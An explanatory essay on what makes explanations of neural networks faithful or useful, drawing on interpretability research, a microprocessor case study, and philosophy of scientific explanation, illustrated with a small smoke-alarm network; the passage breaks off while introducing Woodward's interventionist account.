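# Faithfulness and usefulness in explanations of neural networks

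## What does it mean for an explanation of a neural network to be faithful, or to be useful?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets these values by changing them gradually until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Such networks recognise images, play chess, translate and, as language models, write text. Because nobody writes down the method a trained network uses, the people who build it, rely on it or are affected by its decisions often ask for an explanation. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes, and useful if it improves someone's ability to do something, such as predict, correct or judge the network's behaviour.

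### What there is to explain

A neural network takes in a list of numbers. For an image, these might be the brightness values of the pixels. For text, a list of numbers represents each word or fragment of a word (a token). The first layer multiplies the inputs by its weights, which training sets and which stay the same from one input to another. It then adds up the products and applies a simple function to each sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The results are the layer's activations, which change with the input and are passed to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, such as a score for each category of image or, in a language model, a probability for each token that might come next.

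A computational graph is a diagram of a network's computation. Its nodes are values or components, and its edges show which nodes feed into which. The graph can have a node for every activation or only one for each layer, so the same network has many correct graphs, with different levels of detail.

A person who has the weights can see everything in such a graph. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare that person to a physicist who knows every particle and force exactly and can move any atom at will. A researcher can measure a network exactly, repeat experiments perfectly, and overwrite any value in the computation. Even with this complete knowledge of the parts, people still do not understand how large networks do what they do.

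It helps to distinguish the thing explained from the explanation itself. The thing explained may be one output (why did the network reject this application?), a pattern across many inputs (why does it misread sevens with a crossbar?), or generalization, the network's success on inputs that were not in its training data. The explanation may be a sentence, a set of highlighted words, a short list of rules, a diagram or a piece of pseudocode. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mostly want to explain generalization. A patient who asks about one diagnosis wants something much narrower, and an explanation that answers her question may not explain why the network generalizes.

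Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by the causal steps inside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions on its explanations. First, an explanation must be model-level, meaning that it is about the network itself and not the software around it. By this test, someone who reads a language model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before its answer) is studying the wider system. Second, the explanation must be ontic, meaning that the things it mentions really exist in the network. Third, it must be falsifiable, meaning that it makes predictions that could fail. Fourth, it must be causal-mechanistic, which the companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), describes as identifying a step-by-step causal chain, as opposed to a correlation or a general law. For example, "metals expand when heated" explains a longer rod by a law, while an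 account of atoms vibrating harder and spreading apart gives the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that they don't intend the label as praise, and that work outside their definition may be perfectly good for practical purposes.

### Faithful, or only convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which language processing researchers had often conflated. They define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind a model's output, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation seems to people. For example, a text generator attached to a model and trained on human-written explanations will learn to produce the kinds of reasons people give, but nothing in that training requires those reasons to match what the model did.

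Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the actual basis for the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because an obviously bad one would at least put the judge on guard.

Nobody can certify that an explanation is faithful by reading it and finding it sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person able to do that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also warn against inferring faithfulness from users' results. In their hypothetical example, a display marks parts of a text as important to the model's decision. It marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. People who see the display make better decisions because they trust the outputs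 with sensible-looking marks. The display is a good error signal, but it is false on every input as an account of the model's reasoning, because the marks have no connection with how the model decided.

A firmer test is how closely an explanation's outputs match the network's, which is called behavioural faithfulness. If the explanation is itself a procedure, such as a decision tree, researchers can run it on the same inputs as the network and measure how often the two agree, a score called fidelity. If the explanation is a text or a picture, they can show it to people along with the input and ask them to predict what the network will do, a method called forward simulation.

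Jacovi and Goldberg observe that such tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They record this as a working assumption of the field and leave its merits for later discussion. Models that reason in the same way must make the same predictions, but the converse is false, since school algebra shows that different procedures can give identical outputs.

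Suppose a network receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and outputs *a*² − *b*². It might square both numbers and subtract, or it might compute *a* − *b* and *a* + *b* and multiply them. Both procedures give the same output for every pair of numbers, because *a*² − *b*² = (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*), so testing inputs and outputs cannot show which one the network uses. The procedures differ in their intermediate values. For *a* = 5 and *b* = 3, both output 16, but the first computes 25 and 9 along the way, while the second computes 2 and 8.

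The difference matters as soon as someone changes a value inside the network. If an engineer doubles the first intermediate value in the squaring network, 25 becomes 50 and the output is 41. An engineer who believed the multiplying account would have expected 2 to become 4 and the output to be 32. Her explanation perfectly predicted what the unaltered network would do, but it gave the wrong output for the altered one.

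### Matching the steps

Her account lacked explanatory faithfulness, which requires an explanation to match a model's intermediate activations as well as its output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation *E* as explanatorily faithful to a model *M* over a data distribution *D* to the extent that, for inputs from *D*, the intermediate activations *sᵢ* that *E* gives for each layer *i* closely match *M*'s activations *xᵢ*.

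Whether an explanation is faithful depends on *D*. If *a* and *b* are both zero, the squaring and multiplying procedures produce only zeros, so they match at every step. Someone who checked only that input would accept the wrong account. A claim of faithfulness therefore means little until its author states the inputs over which it holds.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that Nanda and colleagues' (2023) explanation of a network that does modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock, might qualify as faithful. They note that other mechanistic explanations do less well layer by layer. When researchers substitute one of these explanations for part of the network's computation, the network's performance changes noticeably.

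One weakness of the definition is its reliance on layers. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, repeat the definition but point out that the number of layers is an implementation choice, since the same computation can be spread over more layers or flattened into fewer. Researchers have also found circuits (parts of the graph that they claim produce a particular behaviour) that run across layers. Gauderis and colleagues would match components instead, so an explanation should contain enough detail to reconstruct what each component it covers does.

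"Closely" also needs a measure. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which presents a mathematical theory of when a high-level account fits a low-level system, deliberately lets the researcher choose how to score the similarity of two states, which interventions to try and how to combine the scores. Safety may require a perfect match on some inputs, while a rough one is enough on others. Jacovi and Goldberg had already urged the field to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. They argued that an explanation is an approximation, so by definition it loses information and will deviate from the model on some inputs.

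A deeper problem is that there may not be one correct inner account for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is one, which they call the "ur-explanation", an idealized account of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They argue that just as the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true, the success of trained networks would be equally odd if nothing inside them corresponded to the world. This analogy gives some reason to expect structure in a network, but much less reason to expect a single best description of that structure. Gauderis and colleagues cite a result by Sutter and colleagues that any high-level account can be mapped onto any network unless one assumes that networks represent concepts linearly. So without some limit on how a researcher may pair the terms of an explanation with the activations, any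 explanation can pass the test of matching steps, and passing is no evidence that it is faithful.

### Useful to whom, and for what

An explanation's usefulness is how much it improves a particular person's or tool's performance on a particular task, so it cannot be judged from the explanation and the network alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts its reader already has and on what the reader wants to do, since a crude intervention requires less precision than a guarantee. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose evaluating the whole field by whether its findings lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, and whether they work better than simpler methods such as rewording the prompt or training the model further. In their scheme, a clinician needs explanations in terms of clinical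 features, while a policymaker needs a summary of the whole system.

The main tasks require quite different things from an explanation. For predicting behaviour, the user must be able to work out from the explanation what the network will do on untried inputs, or at least where it is likely to fail. The user can be a program, as in the systems Orgad and colleagues describe, which use a model's internal signals to decide whether to return its answer or pass the question to another method.

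To repair a model, a developer needs an explanation that helps locate the fault. If a model shows which words it used, the developer can check whether it used the wrong part of the text or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part, which require different fixes. Other techniques trace an error back to mislabelled training examples. Current circuit methods, according to Orgad and colleagues, produce findings roughly like "layers 7 and 9 interact". A developer looking for a fault would want something more specific and easier to understand.

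People who want to contest a decision are usually not engineers. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes how a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The firm told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The CJEU's judgment also records the Austrian court's observation that the information she received, including her score, showed very good credit standing, although the actual profiling had treated her as a bad risk. The explanation she received was thin and apparently unfaithful. The Court held that she was entitled to learn which of her data the firm had used and how, in a form she could understand. It suggested that the firm might tell her how far different data would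 have changed the result. The ruling covers automated decisions in general, whether or not a neural network makes them.

Explanations need the most complete coverage when they are used to check a model for danger. An auditor wants to know whether the model contains a harmful mechanism that ordinary tests have not set off, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour). An explanation of only the well-understood parts does not answer that question. Orgad and colleagues say that verifying the absence of such mechanisms is largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public.

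Finally, scientific understanding may not inform any immediate decision, but it can still change what people are able to do. For example, Orgad and colleagues cite work in which Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

### Where the two standards part

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, treats faithfulness as the one non-negotiable requirement for an explanation. It says an explanation must also be simple enough to inspect and broad enough to hold beyond the examples that suggested it, and that these requirements are in tension. The imaginary display of marked words was useful but not faithful, while some real models have faithful explanations that aren't useful.

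Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021), studied models that work in two stages. A selector picks out some words of a text, and a predictor gives an answer after seeing only those words. The selected words count as a faithful explanation because they are provably the predictor's only input. But the selector could decide the answer itself and signal it by position, picking words near the start for "positive" and near the end for "negative". Reading the selected words would then not reveal how the model reached its answer. To test for such signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to guess the model's decision from the pattern of selection, without seeing the words. For a model called FRESH, this classifier scored about 35 per cent on a news-topic task where guessing scores 25, and about 11 per cent on a harder task where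 guessing scores 5. The margins are modest and, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, do not prove that the predictor used the pattern. They do show that faithfulness in this sense does not prevent an explanation from being, in their phrase, "faithful, but functionally useless".

Disclosing more may not solve this problem. In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert thought the customer should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula behind her score and the value assigned to her for each factor. The Court of Justice ruled that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that the court took the same view of a detailed description of every step. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the ruling, objects that experts could have condensed the formula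 into something an ordinary consumer would follow, but cannot do so if they never see it. The objection is fair and fits the definition of usefulness, because a formula that is useless to the customer might be very useful to her adviser, although the adviser would have to leave most of it out when explaining the score to her.

The full trace of a neural network, which records every intermediate value the network computes for one input, is the most faithful explanation possible of its output on that input, but may be among the least useful. The trace meets Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness exactly on that input, with no error at any layer under any measure of closeness. Yet they say that such a record is typically not a good explanation.

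## Why is a full record of the computation not a useful explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the full trace of a network's computation the "straightforward explanation" of its output. Every network has such a trace for every input. If a network computes a function *f* that maps the input *x* to the output *y*, the trace lists the simple arithmetic steps that lead from *x* to *y*, so it amounts to a formal proof that *f*(*x*) = *y*. The trace is perfectly faithful, but they object that it is typically neither concise nor illuminating.

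Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, discuss an argument by Erasmus and colleagues that neural networks are already explainable under the classical model of scientific explanation. On that model, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the particular circumstances. For example, the length of a flagpole's shadow follows from the pole's height, the sun's angle and trigonometry. Similarly, a network's output follows from its input and its configuration, which plays the part of the law. Schuster and Boge doubt that a network is anything like a law. They also describe an old difficulty with the classical model, which is that a deduction remains valid if someone adds irrelevant premises, such as a weather report. A valid deduction of an output may therefore contain much that has nothing to do with why the output occurred.

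### A network small enough to trace by hand

Suppose a building has three smoke detectors, each either on (1) or off (0), and a tiny network controls the alarm. The network adds the three inputs to get *s*, then computes two activations, *h*₁ = max(0, *s* − 1) and *h*₂ = max(0, *s* − 2), where "max" means the larger of the two numbers in brackets. The output is *h*₁ − *h*₂, and the alarm rings if the output is 1.

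If the first two detectors are on and the third is off, the input is (1, 1, 0) and the trace is as follows:

- *s* = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2
- *h*₁ = max(0, 2 − 1) = 1
- *h*₂ = max(0, 2 − 2) = 0
- output = 1 − 0 = 1

The alarm rings, and the trace correctly records everything the network computed. But someone who wants to know why the alarm rang would probably like to know three other things. First, the third detector was irrelevant, because if it had also been on, *h*₁ would have been 2, *h*₂ would have been 1 and the output would still have been 1. Second, the first detector was decisive, because if it had been off, both activations would have been 0 and the alarm would not have rung. Third, the network follows a simple rule: the alarm rings when at least two detectors are on.

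| Detectors on (*s*) | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

None of these facts appears in the trace. They all come from comparing it with what the network does on other inputs.

Real traces are also much longer. GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards but has about 124 million parameters (weights and other adjustable values). It performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or about 250 million operations. A person reading one operation per second without stopping would need about eight years for a single token and more than 150 years for a twenty-token prompt.

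### What a faster reader would still lack

The most obvious problem with the trace is its length, and that is the only problem faster reading would solve. Someone who could read a billion operations a second would finish the eight-year trace in a quarter of a second, but she would only have checked that the output follows from the input, which was not in doubt. Compressing the record would not help much either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original data.

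The trace lists every step on an equal footing, so she can't tell from it which steps mattered. Philosophers have competing theories about which details an explanation should pick out, but the trace doesn't single out any. She can't find the important steps by ignoring the zeros, either. When the input is (1, 1, 0), the zero for the third detector is irrelevant, but when the input is (1, 0, 0), the two zeros are the reason the alarm stays silent.

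She also can't tell from the trace what the network would do on another input. The third detector is off in (1, 1, 0), so the network multiplies that detector's weight by zero, and the weight has no effect on any value in the record. This weight is 1 in the alarm network, like the other two, but an otherwise identical network with a weight of 5 there would have the same activations for (1, 1, 0). If only the third detector came on, the original network would output 0, while the other would compute *s* = 5, *h*₁ = 4 and *h*₂ = 3 and ring the alarm. Reading the record of activations faster wouldn't help, because it doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two networks apart.

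The trace may also be in the wrong terms for her question. A building manager who asks why the alarm rang wants to hear that two of the three detectors picked up smoke. The trace contains *s* and *h*₁, which are easy to translate here only because the network is so small and everyone knows what its inputs stand for. In a large network, most of the values have no obvious meaning. Schuster and Boge quote Boge's earlier description of weights, biases and activations as "merely adjustable parameters devoid of content".

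*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) explains why this problem matters more to some people than to others. Zednik takes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys the idea that a system is opaque only to someone who doesn't know the elements relevant to explaining it. A teller at a bank that uses machine learning to assess loans has to know what the income and date-of-birth fields mean and which output is the risk score. An engineer who wants to improve the system has to know about the variables between the inputs and the score. Zednik accepts explanations in terms of parameter values as legitimate, but he argues that they are the wrong kind for many people.

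The trace does help with questions about individual steps. For example, an engineer who suspects that a computer is making arithmetic errors can run the same network on two machines and look for the first value where the traces differ.

### Explanations at different levels

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that people must understand an information-processing machine at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The computational level concerns what the machine does and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. For instance, the order of the goods should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. The algorithmic level concerns how the machine represents its inputs and outputs and what procedure it follows, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The implementation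 level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm as the register, although they share no physical parts.

Marr describes the levels as only loosely coupled, so a complete answer at one may not settle the questions at the others. At the computational level, the alarm network rings when at least two detectors are on, perhaps because its owner doesn't want one faulty detector to empty the building. At the algorithmic level, it counts the active detectors and compares the count with two thresholds. A different network could check each pair of detectors in turn, ring if both detectors in any pair were on, and so always ring in the same cases as the first. The first network is small enough that someone could work out the counting procedure from a few traces, but no number of traces would reveal that the owner was worried about faulty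 detectors.

Marr also explains how a complete record can hide information. Decimal 37 and binary 100101 are the same number, but decimal makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, while binary makes it easy to see whether it is a power of two. Any representation makes some information explicit and leaves the rest in the background, where it may be quite hard to recover. The trace makes every activation explicit, but the rule may be hard to recover from it.

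Researchers disagree about how the three levels apply to neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the trace at the implementation level, together with the matrix multiplications and the hardware, and want interpretability to provide explanations at the other two levels. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, put the study of circuits at the implementation level, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi would regard much of that work as a search for algorithms. This is largely a disagreement about labels, but it leaves unclear which question a researcher is answering when she claims to explain a network "at the implementation level".

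### A chip with nothing hidden

Marr relied mainly on examples, but some experimental evidence also suggests that complete access to a machine does not lead to understanding. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Another team had removed the chip's casing, photographed it under a microscope and worked out the wiring of its 3,510 main transistors. A simulator could then reproduce the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, which came to about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second of activity.

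Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the circuits that add two numbers. Jonas and Kording could therefore compare their results with the right answer, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. They treated each transistor as a brain cell and three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as an animal's behaviours, then applied the standard analyses of neuroscience.

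In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one. The rest, about 1,565, made no difference. They point out that the transistors carry out simple functions such as addition and have no special connection with any game. They therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, as a neuroscientist might, that the chip contains transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

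The other analyses were not much better. Some transistors switched on at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined was directly related to that brightness. A statistical method for finding which regions influence which others identified some connections correctly, but when the chip ran Pitfall, it missed the influence of the accumulator (where the chip keeps results) on the registers (its other small stores of data). Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. The methods found real structure, but none came close to the account of fetching, decoding and adding that engineering students learn.

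Jonas and Kording's study does not show that every method would have failed. Their simulations covered only the start of each game, and they presented the study as a check on the naive use of familiar techniques. They thought it would have helped to control exactly which instructions the chip was running, or to know in advance that it contained adders and look for them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes that the study lacked a prior theory rather than data, and argues that current AI interpretability repeats the mistake by "draping correlation maps" over networks. That is unfair to activation patching, one of the techniques it lists, because researchers who use it replace an activation and observe the effect. But disabling a transistor is also an intervention, and its results were just as misleading. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests,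 more optimistically, that researchers might recover the chip's organisation by experimenting systematically on one module after another and using the wiring diagram, but adds that nobody knows what the brain's modules are.

Trained networks are easier to study than the chip in one way, because researchers can choose any input and so try to isolate one computation at a time. They are harder to study in another way, because a short description of their organisation may not exist. The chip has such a description because people designed it in parts with separate jobs.

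### Rerunning the computation

A researcher who has the network can learn more than a single trace shows by changing an input or an activation, running the computation again and comparing the results. Such a comparison showed that the third detector was irrelevant. The explanation comes from the comparison, though, and the original trace is only one of the things compared. Running the computation again also requires the network itself, not just the record of one run.

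She must then decide what to change, which can be difficult even with three detectors. Suppose she studies the input (1, 1, 0) and sets *h*₂ to zero. Nothing changes, because *h*₂ is already zero, so she might conclude that it has no effect. But when all three detectors are on, *h*₂ is 1, and without it the output would be 2 instead of 1. She might instead start with all three detectors on and switch off each one in turn, leaving the other two on. The alarm rings every time, so she might conclude that none of the detectors matters. To discover her mistake, she has to switch off two at once.

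Jonas and Kording disabled transistors only one at a time. Testing every pair would take more than six million runs for each game, and a language model has far more parts than the chip. A researcher can't run every experiment, so she needs some idea of how the system might work before she can choose which ones to run. Full access makes it much easier to test an explanation, but she still has to come up with one.

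### A much more capable reader

Usefulness depends on the reader, so a trace that is useless to a person might be useful to someone far more intelligent. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) suggest in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that if humans can never understand a network trained on a complex task, "super-human entities" built with future AI might be able to.

Even such a reader could not tell from the activations alone whether the weight of the third detector was 1 or 5. If the record also included all the weights, she could work out what the network would do on other inputs, discover the rule and express it in whatever terms her question required. But she would then be constructing the explanation herself from the weights, and the trace would add nothing, because she could calculate it from the weights and the input. If the building manager asked her why the alarm rang,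 she would presumably tell him about the smoke, because the trace would still be no use to him.

### The training procedure as a shorter explanation

Lillicrap and Kording propose that, at least for now, people best understand a network through its architecture, its training objective and the rule that adjusts its weights. They note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. Students understand the code and can use it to build new systems, but neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt they understood how the trained network distinguished cats from dogs.

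Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on how far a skill can be compressed. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play without ever losing. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. Much of what a person knows about objects is also hard to compress, such as the facts that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. They infer that a network that handles such a world must contain a lot of detail that can't be compressed. They also doubt a popular comparison with gases, which Marr had used too. Temperature and pressure can describe a gas without a list of every particle because the atoms are interchangeable, whereas each brain cell may be unique and have its own long history.

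This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will find a short description that could replace a whole network, but a weaker reason to doubt that particular things a network does have short explanations, since these don't have to reproduce everything the network has learned. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) extracted recognisable concepts of nuclear physics from networks trained on nuclear data. However, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes explainable AI as still far from its goal of accounting for everything language models do.

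Facts about training can explain some behaviour that a trace would leave unexplained. Ku and colleagues describe work by McCoy and colleagues, who reasoned that a model trained to predict the next token should do better when the correct answer is common in text, even on tasks where this ought to make no difference. They asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write 30 more often. McCoy and colleagues could predict this kind of error without examining any activations. A trace of one failed count would contain every step that led to the wrong number, but it would not show that the error had anything to do with how common the number is in text.

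The training procedure is a short explanation only if it leaves out the training data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) calls the dataset an "undeniably non-compact" component and asks whether a description of how vision works must include all of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Lillicrap and Kording concede that nobody can communicate the data so that another person would grasp it as a whole.

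A short description of how a network was trained may not be enough to tell how it works, either. Kitouni and colleagues note that networks trained on simple arithmetic can learn different algorithms, sometimes several at once, depending on their random starting values and on settings such as the learning rate. A complete description of the training, including every random number and every example, would determine the result but would not be short.

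Even a complete recipe for building a neural network might not answer someone's question. If a network had scored the Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract, its training code would have shown her how the firm built the system, but she wanted to know which of her data had counted against her.

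## How much detail should an explanation contain?

An explanation of a network's output has to leave out most of what the network computed. Leaving out details without saying anything false is called abstraction. Idealization, by contrast, is deliberately saying something false to make a pattern clear. Philosophers of science disagree about whether abstraction can make an explanation better or only shorter and easier to follow.

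### Deducing the outcome

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, gave the classical model of explanation a precise form, known as the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means "concerning laws"). One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury briefly drops because the glass warms first and expands, leaving more room inside. Once the heat reaches the mercury, it rises because it expands more than the glass. The laws of thermal expansion and the facts about this thermometer together entail both movements.

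Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation. Its premises must logically entail the description of the event, include general laws that the deduction needs, be testable at least in principle by experiment or observation, and be true. They added that an explanation isn't fully adequate unless someone who had its premises in time could have predicted the event. They considered it incomplete to say that a car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone.

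The alarm network's trace for the input (1, 1, 0) meets this standard almost perfectly. Its premises are true and testable, they entail that the alarm rings, and anyone who knew them beforehand could have predicted the ringing. The only doubt, raised by Schuster and Boge, is whether a network is anything like a law.

Hempel and Oppenheim's model allows irrelevant premises because it requires the laws to be necessary for the deduction, but not the particular circumstances. A ban on unused premises would exclude a weather report, but the trace would still include the state of the third detector, because the network uses that state to calculate *s* even though it made no difference to whether the alarm rang.

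The philosopher Brad Weslake points out a related difficulty. If explaining an event means showing that people should have expected it, two sound deductions that justify the same expectation should be equally good explanations. Given how the network works, "the first two detectors were on and the third was off" and "at least two detectors were on" both entail that the alarm rings. Hempel's original model of explanation provides no reason to prefer either. Weslake finds a hint of a solution in Hempel's later remark about how much a law allows people to predict. That standard would favor the second premise, which covers four of the eight possible inputs while the first covers only one, but it isn't part of the original model.

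### The complete account and its parts

Scientists often give explanations that contain no laws. For example, they might say that a Geiger counter is clicking because it is near a rock that contains uranium. Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, wanted to count such answers as explanations without giving up the idea that laws are central to science. He proposed that every event has an "ideal explanatory text", which contains a full account of why it occurred. A statement is explanatory to the extent that it would help someone who didn't know this text answer questions about it. The remark about uranium reveals one central feature of the text and leaves out radioactive decay and the workings of the counter.

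Railton's ideal text would describe every link in the chain of causes, derive the laws involved and cover every level of analysis, so it might be infinitely long. He thought scientists should aim to be able to produce any part of it, not to write the whole text, and he expected them to give people no more than the situation requires. The ideal text for the ringing alarm would include the trace, the physics of the detectors, the history of the network's training and the rule that the alarm rings when at least two detectors are on. The trace is long, but it is only a small part of this text and doesn't contain the rule.

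In *Causal Explanation* (1986), David Lewis defended a similar view based on causes instead of laws. He held that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. An icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner might together have caused a car crash, and each had causes of its own. The birth of the driver's paternal grandmother is also part of the history, but few people who ask about the crash would want to know about it. The information an explanation provides can be abstract, or even negative. If someone asks why a CIA agent was present when a politician dropped dead, the answer "coincidence" is informative because it rules out a plot.

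Lewis listed several ways an explanation can go wrong. The information may be false, too slight, already known to the listener, or about the wrong part of the causal history. The listener may also get more than he can handle, or get it in a jumble. Lewis remarked that the same faults can occur when someone describes Melbourne's rail and tram network, so he saw no need for a special theory of what makes explanations suit their audience. The trace is true and detailed, but it has one of the faults on his list because it gives the building manager more than he can handle, which makes it hard for him to find what he wants.

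For Railton and Lewis, then, the fault is mainly in giving someone the trace, not in the information it contains. Railton held that a statement carries at least as much information as any statement it implies. Lewis considered it a defect, other things being equal, for information to be "unduly disjunctive", meaning that it leaves open possibilities that are too different from one another. "The first two detectors were on and the third was off" implies "at least two detectors were on" and leaves open only one possibility instead of four, so it gives at least as good information about this particular event.

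The rule better explains why the alarm rings in general. Lewis said that explaining a kind of event means giving information about what the causal histories of such events have in common, and all the alarm's histories include at least two active detectors. But when the manager asks about a single occasion, Lewis's account gives him no reason to prefer the rule unless he wants general information. Other philosophers think the irrelevant detail makes the explanation worse even for a single occasion.

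### Removing what makes no difference

In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens distinguished the factors that influence an event from those that make a difference to whether it occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with a window broken by a rock. A complete physical description would include many influences on exactly how the glass shattered, but most of them made no difference to whether it shattered. The state of the third detector is also an influence that makes no difference to whether the event occurs.

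Strevens's procedure for finding the difference-makers, which he calls the kairetic account, has the following steps:

1. Begin with a true causal model of the event. Its premises must entail that the event occurs, and the steps of the deduction must follow the causal process that produced it.
2. Remove any premise that the deduction can do without.
3. Replace the remaining premises with weaker, more general ones, as long as they still entail the event.
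4. Stop before the model combines processes that are too unlike each other.

Strevens requires a model to be cohesive, which means roughly that the processes it covers must be close neighbours according to fundamental physics. Without this requirement, "a rock hit the window" could be weakened to "a rock hit the window or there was a sonic boom". Since a sonic boom can also break a window, the weaker statement would still entail, with the right details, that the glass broke, but it seems a worse explanation. According to a review of Strevens's book *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the procedure is meant to find the best combination of generality, cohesion and accuracy.

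The procedure is easy to run on the alarm network. Suppose the network's weights stay fixed and the bell also has a test button that rings it directly.

| Premise | Does it entail that the alarm rings? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The first and second detectors were on and the third was off | Yes | Starting model |
| The first and second detectors were on | Yes | The third detector can go |
| The first detector was on | No, because *s* might be 1 | The second detector must stay |
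| At least two detectors were on | Yes | A more general premise |
| At least one detector was on | No, because *s* might be 1 | Too general |
| At least two detectors were on, or someone pressed the button | Yes | Too unlike to combine |

The intermediate values become more general along with the inputs. The trace has *s* = 2, *h*₁ = 1 and *h*₂ = 0, while the final explanation requires only that *s* was at least 2 and that *h*₁ was therefore greater than *h*₂ by 1. The final explanation contains the fact that at least two detectors were on and an abstract account of how the network turned that into ringing.

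Removing premises without generalising them would have been less satisfactory. If all three detectors are on, the procedure could drop any one of them and stop at any of three pairs, with no reason to prefer one pair over another. The more general premise avoids this arbitrary choice because it is true of every pair.

The answer also depends on what we hold fixed. If the weights count as premises too, an explanation could keep the fact that the third detector was off and drop its weight, which has no effect for this input. Or it could drop the detector's state, but it would then need a premise that the weight was not negative, since a weight of −5 would have kept the alarm silent if the detector had been on. Strevens allows scientists to presuppose part of a causal story and explain the rest, an arrangement he calls a framework. The building manager can presuppose the whole network, but the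 engineer who built it probably can't.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* raise a further worry about removing premises. Suppose that Billy's rock shatters a bottle, but Suzy's rock would have shattered it if his had not. Because Suzy's throw seems enough to entail that the bottle broke, someone might drop the premise that Billy threw and so blame Suzy. Requiring a model to follow the actual causal process offers some protection against this mistake. The same mistake is possible with a network in which one component can take over from another. The trace is useful here after all, because it shows which component was active on this input.

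Strevens's idea of cohesion is harder to apply to networks, since fundamental physics doesn't help much in deciding whether two computations are alike. In the alarm network, the four inputs that ring the bell all act through the same sum and the same two thresholds, so grouping them is natural. In the network that checks each pair of detectors separately, a different component might ring the bell for each input. For that network, "the first and second detectors were on" may be the better explanation of this ringing. The right amount of abstraction can therefore depend on the mechanism, even when two networks always give the same outputs.

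### Scarlet, red and coloured

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives another account of difference-making, based on interventions. An intervention changes one factor in such a way that any effect on the outcome must come through that factor. If some intervention on a factor would change the outcome, the factor is a cause. A good explanation also lets people say what would have happened if things had been different.

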